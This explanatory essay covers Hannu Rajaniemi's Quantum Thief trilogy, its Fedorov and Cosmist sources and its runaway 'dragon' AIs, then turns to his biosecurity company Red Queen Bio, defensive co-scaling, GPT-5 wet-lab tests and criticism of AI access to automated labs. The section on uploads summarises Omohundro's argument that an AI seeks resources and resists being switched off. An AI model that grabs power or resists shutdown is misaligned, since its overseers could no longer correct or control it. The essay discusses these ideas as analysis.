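Stross went further in a mid-2011 blog post, *Federov's Rapture*, calling Fedorov's writings "one of the taproots of Extropian thought". The Extropians were a group of mostly American transhumanists prominent in the 1990s. He ended by asking whether transhumanism was a rational, secular theory or a "bizarre off-shoot of Russian Orthodox Christianity", and whether the answer should affect how people judge it.

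Both movements regard death as a problem for technology to solve and expect people to spread into space. But Gwern argues that Fedorov's ideas did not shape the Western movement, because hardly anyone in the West could have read him in time. The main English collection of his work came out only in 1990, long after his supposed heirs had published their own ideas. They include Robert Ettinger, who launched cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), and the scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal. Gwern finds no trace of Fedorov in any of them, and no claim by his translators that he influenced the West.

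Other writers support the point about translation. Elhefnawy wrote in 2007 that only portions of Fedorov's work were available in English, in books so rare that most university libraries lacked them. A speaker in a conversation published by the art platform e-flux says much the same, though Japanese readers had a translation by the 1940s. The New Atlantis was also "more cautious" than Stross about any influence, even though its writer plainly dislikes transhumanism and might have welcomed an embarrassing origin for it.

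Gwern also argues, less convincingly, that most of Rajaniemi's readers had never heard of Fedorov. People often don't know where their ideas came from, so this would be true even if Stross were right. Fedorov's ideas could also have reached the West without his name attached, for example through Tsiolkovsky and the early enthusiasts for space travel, and Gwern's evidence about books doesn't rule this out. But Stross needs to show that it happened, and according to Gwern he only pointed out that one movement came before the other. That order doesn't show influence. Elhefnawy, for example, says Tipler arrived at his idea of resurrection by simulation without depending on Fedorov.

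Stross's last question is easier to answer. Readers on the forum LessWrong, in the thread *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*, complained of guilt by association. One pointed out that Fedorov's religion would matter only if today's transhumanists shared some of his mistaken beliefs. Whether cryonics works depends on what freezing does to brain tissue, regardless of where the idea came from.

Gwern reports that Rajaniemi doesn't endorse Stross's thesis and presents Cosmism as a much later influence. It is also unclear from their conversations whether Rajaniemi or Stross introduced the other to Fedorov. Stross's post came out about ten months after *The Quantum Thief*, so it may have been Rajaniemi who told Stross. Gwern thinks Cosmism was useful to the trilogy because it wasn't Western transhumanism. In his reading, it gave the Sobornost a morality new to most readers, so they couldn't simply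 sort the factions into familiar political camps.

### The dragons and the problem of telling a story

Rajaniemi has given no comparable account of where the dragons, his inhuman AIs, came from. According to Orion's Arm, attempts to build true AI in the trilogy's history went so badly that everyone stopped the research, and the surviving creations became weapons for killing worlds.

The Sobornost and the dragons have several possible sources. Rajaniemi told Locus that Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men*, which he read in Finnish translation, had left "a huge impression", and he singled out its "brain towers", giant artificial brains that enslave and then exterminate the people who built them. Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) already had mind uploading and an inhuman AI disguised as a cat, according to the news agency AFP. Gwern spotted an allusion in the trilogy to a dragon that players of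 the online game *EverQuest* killed in 2003, though its designers meant it to be unkillable. That dragon may have suggested the name for Rajaniemi's, though Gwern doesn't make that connection.

The dragons' purpose is easier to see, since banning them keeps the story on a human scale. Gwern compares humans faced with the minds that technology might otherwise produce to a chimpanzee faced with the global economy, which it can't understand, let alone affect.

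In Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), physics divides the galaxy into zones, and superhuman minds can exist only in the outermost one. People in the Slow Zone, which includes Earth, cannot build one, so stories about human-level characters are still possible there. Rajaniemi's superhuman minds, the dragons, can exist anywhere, and only an agreement among the factions restricts them. Dragons sacrifice all human values to power and growth, so the factions treat them as a last resort, much like nuclear weapons.

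The plot depends on an agreement being less secure than a law of nature. Matjek Chen, the Founder who most wants to abolish death, destroys Earth by unleashing creatures described in SFcrowsnest's review of *The Causal Angel* as "conscienceless, self-replicating Dragons". The nuclear comparison understates the risk he takes, because a weapon that copies itself may also attack whoever released it. That should make a ban easier to keep, since breaking it is dangerous even for a side that nobody can punish. The dragons also help explain why the Sobornost hasn't already won. Gwern thinks the novels imply that containing the existing ones takes up too much of its strength.

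Rajaniemi described a similar containment in 2012, when he told Jewell that a paradox from quantum mechanics had given him "an interesting imprisonment mechanism" for *The Fractal Prince*. He compared it to the jars and lamps of *The Arabian Nights*, which hold a dangerous creature that "you release at your peril". But he was describing a plot that combined physics with folklore and didn't mention AI.

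The most direct evidence of what he thought about the dragons is second-hand. The 2015 SelfAwarePatterns post reports that Rajaniemi said in an interview that he didn't necessarily expect things to turn out this way, but that it was a useful plot device for keeping the story between human-like agents. The post doesn't name the interview. It could be the August 2014 conversation with Danaylov, but Danaylov's written introduction doesn't mention dragons. The remark doesn't appear in the SciFiNow, SFX or Locus interviews.

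The remark is plausible, since it fits the dragons' role in the books and Rajaniemi's general view that a story should follow from its assumptions. But the wording is a blogger's, and Rajaniemi could have said "not necessarily" while thinking dragons quite likely.

His praise for Gwern's review doesn't settle the matter either. Gwern's note on the dragons mentions Vinge's death, which came a week after Rajaniemi posted his praise. At least part of the note was therefore written later, and Rajaniemi may not have seen its account of the dragons.

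### Are uploads safer than designed AI?

Taken as a claim about real technology, the dragons suggest that it would be safer to copy human minds than to design new ones. The argument goes like this:

1. An AI that optimises without limit will pursue power and growth at the expense of everything else.
2. Nothing that people value will survive this.
3. An uploaded mind starts out with a human being's values.
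4. It keeps those values when its owners copy it, edit it and put it to work.
5. Therefore, a society that wants powerful minds should upload people instead of designing AI.

Rajaniemi doesn't assert any of these steps in the SciFiNow, SFX or Locus interviews. The dragons in his novels behave in line with the argument, but if SelfAwarePatterns reported him correctly, he declined to predict that real AIs would be like them.

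Gwern links the note on dragons to *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that makes a serious case for the claim about power and growth. Omohundro argued that an AI with almost any goal will tend to acquire resources and protect itself, because it can achieve more with more resources and if nobody switches it off. Even a chess program designed only to win could use extra computers. But Omohundro said these tendencies would appear unless designers counteracted them. His argument is a reason to expect dragons from careless design, but it leaves open whether careful designers could build something better, which nobody in the trilogy manages to do.

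The claim that uploads keep their values is much weaker. An owner who can edit a mind can remove anything that makes it reluctant to work, such as pity or a wish to rest. Even without editing, an owner who runs many slightly different copies and keeps the most productive will gradually select for productivity over everything else. This is also optimisation, and nothing in it protects human values. The Dilemma Prison, which copies its winners, houses the All-Defector. By the end of the trilogy, the All-Defector's plan is at least as ambitious as anything a dragon does. It intends to rewrite the laws of physics so that this universe can erase all the others.

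The gogols are a different kind of counterexample, because they show what can go wrong even if uploads stay perfectly human. The Founders began as people, and they enslave billions of others. Gwern's summary describes one of them, Sumanguru, as defined by a desire for "blood & fire & electricity & screaming children". People have always had such desires, but uploading makes them more dangerous because a Founder can staff an army with copies of himself, while a human tyrant needs soldiers and officials who may refuse an order or change sides. Another reviewer at Strange Horizons says the Sobornost does this with millions of copies of each mind.

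Someone who favours uploads could reply that slavery is still better than extinction, because enslaved gogols might one day go free, whereas a dragon would leave nobody to rescue. This is reasonable if all that matters is whether anything of value survives. It is less convincing to a gogol, who may face unlimited forced labour and can't escape it by dying. Comparing the two technologies would require weighing both how likely and how bad each outcome is, and the novels provide no basis for estimating the likelihood.

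The argument also needs uploading to arrive before artificial general intelligence. SelfAwarePatterns notes that it did in the trilogy, so people had another source of powerful minds when they gave up on AI. If AI came first, they would have to hold back a working technology while they waited for one that didn't yet exist. Working on uploading might not help, because researchers who learned enough about the brain to copy it could use the same knowledge to build nonhuman minds.

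## Rajaniemi on AI and biological threats

By 2024, Rajaniemi was talking mostly about how to protect the human body, whereas the characters in his trilogy often escape death by leaving theirs. In April of that year he proposed an "immune-computer interface" in a thread of public posts, and he discussed the idea on the Existential Hope podcast. The Foresight Institute's episode listing, *On Being a Sci-Fi Author and Biotech Entrepreneur*, describes the interface as existing "at present, only in sci-fi".

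His company HelixNano was already working on part of it. The Foresight Institute describes the company's goal as "a unified interface to the immune system" based on messenger RNA, or mRNA, the molecule that carries the instructions cells follow to build proteins. An mRNA vaccine gives cells the instructions for a harmless piece of a virus, from which the immune system learns to recognise the virus. Because the instructions are written in four chemical letters, a designer can compose them on a computer. A full interface would presumably also send information from the immune system to a computer, so that the computer could detect what the immune system was fighting and help it respond.

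This raises a question that also arises in the Oubliette, where a hidden ruler could edit everyone's memories. Whoever could send instructions to millions of people's immune systems could protect them very quickly, but would also have great power over them. Rajaniemi's novel *Darkome*, which he calls a "near-future biotech thriller", also came out in 2024. He later said that writing it had affected his view of who should control defensive technology.

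### From HelixNano to Red Queen Bio

HelixNano also helped OpenAI create tests of the biological risks of AI models, OpenAI's chief strategy officer Jason Kwon told Seetharaman in *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons*. Rajaniemi has written that the two companies also tried to push the limits of what AI could do in biology, and were surprised to see models invent "genuinely new wet lab methods". (A wet lab is one where people handle liquids, chemicals and biological samples.) He saw a path to superhuman drug designers, but "couldn't ignore the shadow of superhuman virus designers".

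He and Nikolai Eroshenko, his co-founder at HelixNano, therefore spun out a second company, Red Queen Bio, and announced it on 13 November 2025. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice she must run as fast as she can just to stay in the same place.

The launch statement promised a publication about the new laboratory methods, and OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) followed on 16 December. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio had used a harmless system to test whether the model GPT-5 could improve molecular cloning, a routine technique in which scientists join pieces of DNA and put them into bacteria, which copy them. In each of five rounds, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten changes to the joining step, and scientists tested them and fed the best results into the next prompt. They ran 44 reactions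 in total. GPT-5 also proposed 13 ways of getting the DNA into the bacteria, in a single round with no feedback.

The best combination produced 79 times as many correct clones as the standard protocol from the same amount of DNA. Most of that came from a simple change in how the scientists handled the bacteria, which improved efficiency 36-fold by itself, and other researchers had already reported a similar approach. The more inventive change was to add two proteins that, as far as OpenAI knows, nobody had used together in this way. It improved efficiency only 2.6-fold. (Multiplying the two gains gives about 94, somewhat more than the 79 the scientists measured.)

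The 2.6-fold gain is nevertheless the better evidence for Rajaniemi's claim that models had invented something. When the scientists added either protein alone, efficiency fell below that of the standard protocol, so the gain came from the combination. Eroshenko told Axios that he had seen "some glimpses of creativity" (*GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work*, 2025). Miles Wang of OpenAI cautioned that it was "not a foundational breakthrough in molecular biology".

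The result is also narrow. The scientists tried each reaction only once in the first screening, and many of the eight they retested did less well the second time. OpenAI doesn't expect the new joining method to replace the standard one for most purposes. The experiment shows that a model could contribute a new idea to a well-defined laboratory problem with quick feedback, which is far from superhuman design of drugs or viruses.

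### Defensive co-scaling

Rajaniemi calls Red Queen Bio's core thesis *defensive co-scaling*. He contrasts the new problem with traditional biodefence, which he says deals with "relatively static threats and flat budgets". His reasoning has four parts:

1. Biological risk grows exponentially with AI capabilities.
2. Governments can't increase their biodefence budgets exponentially.
3. Defenders can keep up only by building on the same leading models and computing power that drive AI progress.
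4. They also need money that grows with the AI industry, and governments can help to provide it by creating the right market incentives.

Some invented numbers show why the growth rates matter so much to him. If the threat doubles every year and a government raises its biodefence budget by 5% a year, after five years the threat is 32 times as large and the budget only 1.28 times. If biodefence instead received a fixed share of AI spending, and that spending also doubled every year, its funding would grow 32-fold too. Defence would then keep up with the threat only if each dollar kept buying as much protection as before.

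Rajaniemi gave no measurement to support the claim that risk grows exponentially. The non-profit Active Site has since tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work related to viruses. It gave some of its 153 novices access to leading models with the safety filters off, and the rest only the internet. After eight weeks, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group had completed the whole workflow. Those percentages represent about four and five people, far too few to rule out a modest benefit. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The trial is evidence that models from the first half of 2025 could not turn a beginner into a competent virologist, but it shows little about how much they would help an expert or what later models can do.

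The claim about budgets is mostly right, but governments can increase spending quickly after an attack. American biodefence funding rose from about $700 million in 2001 to nearly $8 billion in 2005, after someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists. Much of the money went on anthrax. A congressional investigation found in 2021 that one anthrax vaccine had taken up nearly half the national medical stockpile's budget for a decade. This supports Rajaniemi's worry about static threats, since a government that prepares for the last attack may have little defence against a new one.

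### Speed in the laboratory and in the clinic

Red Queen Bio's work shows which parts of biodefence might keep pace with AI. *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's models design antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to recognise and block viruses. The company then grows cells to make and test the candidates, and feeds the results back into the models. In January 2026 it announced a partnership with AbTherx, which supplies mice engineered to produce human antibodies and reported usable data in less than three months (AbTherx, 2026). Better models and more computing power could plausibly speed up this cycle of design and testing.

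They would help much less with the steps that follow. The company is starting with bird flu and other influenza viruses, and plans its first clinical trials for 2027, more than a year after its launch. Trials take time because researchers have to give people the drug and wait for the results. Constantin quotes Olivia Scharfman of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, who said in the Wall Street Journal, "We don't have years to design a countermeasure." But even if a company could design one in an afternoon, it would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

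Rajaniemi's answer is to "pre-build" countermeasures before anyone needs them. Eroshenko, now the company's chief executive, is also trying to make manufacturing easier. He told the Journal that the more tightly antibodies bind, "the less of them you need", so the same factory could protect more people.

Pre-building is difficult because somebody has to guess what to prepare for. In 2010 Rajaniemi thought the future was changing too fast for novelists to foresee, yet his company now depends on anticipating threats. It can reduce the problem by looking for antibodies that work against whole families of viruses, and it wants to move on from influenza to several other families. But if it guesses wrong, it will have to start again from the design stage, with the clinical work still ahead.

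### Who would pay

Rajaniemi argued in the launch statement that economic incentives ultimately favor his position, because AI investors won't tolerate "unpriced tail risk on the scale of COVID or bigger". A tail risk is the risk of an unlikely event with very large costs. It is unpriced if the people who create it don't pay for it.

But investors tolerate such risks all the time when other people bear the losses. A pandemic would hurt AI companies too, but most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares in them. Each company would also prefer its competitors to pay for the defences, since it would benefit either way.

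Rajaniemi partly concedes this when he says governments must create market incentives, as they have for other safety-critical industries. He also wants to borrow from catastrophe insurance. If the law made AI developers buy insurance against biological disasters, for example, they would pay higher premiums for riskier models, and insurers would have a reason to fund vaccines and antibodies to reduce their expected payouts. But an insurer would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and no insurer could cover the full cost of a pandemic worse than COVID.

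Rajaniemi wrote that the company was "committed to cracking the business model for AI biosecurity", which means that at launch it had a theory about who should pay but was still looking for a way to get them to.

### Two disagreements with d/acc

Rajaniemi says defensive co-scaling was "very much inspired" by d/acc, a proposal from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin wants people to develop defensive, decentralised technologies faster, so that defence gains on offence without handing power to a central authority.

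Rajaniemi disagrees with him about whether people can build purely defensive capabilities first. He thinks these have to "piggyback on general capabilities". This is convincing for drugs, because a model that can design a good antibody needs a broad understanding of biology, and its developers can't confine that understanding to defence. It is less convincing for simpler protections such as better ventilation and air filters, which remove many airborne pathogens from a room, including unidentified ones, and can be installed without a frontier AI model. Someone could therefore accept Rajaniemi's argument about antibodies and still prefer to spend any additional money on filters.

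He also doubts that decentralisation alone can keep defenders ahead, and adds that writing *Darkome* "in part changed my mind on this". Decentralised biotechnology is appealing because people who can make their own medicines don't depend on a company or government that might refuse them. But attackers get the same tools. A single untrustworthy member can make a community of otherwise well-meaning biohackers (amateurs who do biological engineering outside the usual institutions) dangerous, while defenders have to protect everybody.

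Rajaniemi didn't explain which part of the novel changed his mind. Working through the premise in detail may have revealed a consequence he had overlooked, though a plot can't show how often people would misuse such tools, since the author decides that. The word "alone" means he can still favour spreading defensive tools widely, as long as people combine this with something else.

### The AGI race

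Rajaniemi also made his clearest remarks about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, in the launch statement. He wrote that "fast AI timelines" and high stakes make it easy to feel trapped, but that the incentives driving the race "are not physical laws" and are "no more real than others we can create".

He is right that people made these incentives, but a company may still be unable to escape them alone. The prisoner's dilemma from his first novel shows why. Suppose two AI companies play it with Axelrod's payoffs, where being cautious counts as cooperating and racing as defecting. Both will race. Now suppose a government imposes a charge of 3 on any company that races. Racing against a cautious company then yields 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 for being cautious. Racing against another racer yields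 −2 instead of 1, which is less than the 0 for being cautious. The charge makes caution the better choice whatever the other company does.

In this example an outside authority changes the payoffs. A biodefence company can't do that, but it could persuade governments to try, and Rajaniemi says Red Queen Bio is talking to policymakers in the United States and abroad. His proposal also conflicts a little with his hope of changing the incentives, because it would couple defence to the technological and financial forces behind the race. If the race slowed, the money for defence might disappear. The threat would also grow more slowly, but the models already built would remain.

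On 27 May 2026 he discussed the company for an hour and 48 minutes on the Core Memory podcast. According to the description on Metacast, he will "terrify and then perhaps comfort" listeners. The description lists human "bad actors" and "AI systems run amok" as the company's opponents. It describes the company's job as inventing "all sorts of dark scenarios" and then finding ways to defeat them. This is the programme's wording, so it's weak evidence of how likely Rajaniemi thinks a runaway AI is.

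He had been more direct on social media the previous November, when he wrote that he and his colleagues were "very concerned" about AI systems having direct control of automated laboratories and DNA synthesis in the future. An AI with that access could do harm without human help.

### Samin's criticism and the replies

That remark was part of a reply to Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner. Two days after the launch, Samin posted that "automated virus-producing equipment is insane", especially if OpenAI had access to it. He asked whether Red Queen Bio had equipment able to produce viruses and was automating it, whether it would produce viruses or design new ones, and whether OpenAI or its models would have access.

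Rajaniemi called the post inaccurate. He said the company used AI to generate countermeasures and trained its "defender AI" in safe model systems, meaning harmless stand-ins for real threats. He wrote that a founding question had been whether it could do this without increasing the risk, and that "the answer is yes, with certain boundaries in place". According to Samin, Rajaniemi never answered the specific questions. Samin also reported that people close to the company had confirmed its equipment could produce viruses, while pointing out that such equipment is normal in a biology laboratory.

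Samin then raised the matter on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where several readers defended the company. One complained that he had left out the launch statement, which made the company's defensive purpose clear, and Samin added it. Another pointed out that the founders could have kept working on HelixNano and said nothing about the dangers, and thought it perverse to attack them for trying to address the problem. Others said that a company needn't answer every hostile question on social media and that its silence was poor evidence of wrongdoing.

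These replies defend the founders' motives well, but they do less to answer Samin's worry about access, because well-intentioned people can also have accidents or lose control of their equipment. Samin accepted that there could be a case for risky research to develop protection, if it came with strong security and a great deal of openness.

The December publication made his question about automation more pressing. In the main experiment, human scientists carried out GPT-5's suggestions. OpenAI also describes a robot that Red Queen Bio had built with another company, Robot on Rails, which uses a language model to turn plain-English protocols into actions. When the robot carried out one of GPT-5's protocols, it achieved 89% of the improvement that human scientists did, though it produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies. The robot was clumsy, and its work was harmless and supervised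 by humans, but the system was an early version of the combination that Rajaniemi had said worried him, so outsiders had good reason to ask what limits the company had set.

Red Queen Bio has since answered part of this. Constantin reports that by September 2026 the company was saying it never makes or isolates dangerous pathogens and never conducts dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. If true, this addresses the most alarming possibilities Samin raised. But the company still decides what counts as "dangerous", and the statement doesn't cover which AI systems can control which machines. A company in this field has good reasons not to publish everything it knows about threats, but it could still let independent inspectors check its equipment and access controls.

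### Rajaniemi's financial interest

Rajaniemi now warns about a danger that his own company, where he is executive director, hopes to make money by preventing. OpenAI led the company's first investment round of $15 million, alongside Cerberus Ventures, Fifty Years and Halcyon Futures, and by September 2026 it had raised $36 million in total. His earlier enthusiasm for an immune-computer interface also matched what HelixNano was trying to sell.

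OpenAI builds the models that could increase the risk, invests in a company that defends against it, and published the joint experiment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and board member Nicole Seligman had previously invested in HelixNano and received shares in Red Queen Bio as part of the deal. Kwon held a stake worth less than $2,500 through the startup incubator Y Combinator. An OpenAI spokesperson told Seetharaman that these executives took no part in approving the investment, and that the company's chief compliance officer and board members without a conflict reviewed it instead.

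The recusal deals with the worry that Altman might have used OpenAI's money to benefit himself, but OpenAI still has an interest in the argument. Defensive co-scaling implies that people should respond to dangerous AI by building defences with more AI, a convenient conclusion for a company that sells it. Kwon made much the same case when he said one of the best ways to reduce the risk is "more technology".

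This is a reason to want independent evidence for claims for which Rajaniemi offers only his word, particularly that risk is growing exponentially and that defenders must rely on the leading models. It doesn't make his argument wrong, and he may well have started the company because he was already worried. His remarks that the business model is unsolved, and that no company, AI lab or government can achieve co-scaling alone, are easier to trust, because a founder looking for investors gains little by making them.

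Red Queen Bio is a public benefit corporation, a company committed to a social purpose as well as profit. Rajaniemi says its governance puts that mission ahead of any individual partnership. This would be difficult if its researchers concluded that the next model from OpenAI, their lead investor, was too dangerous to release, because they would have to say so.
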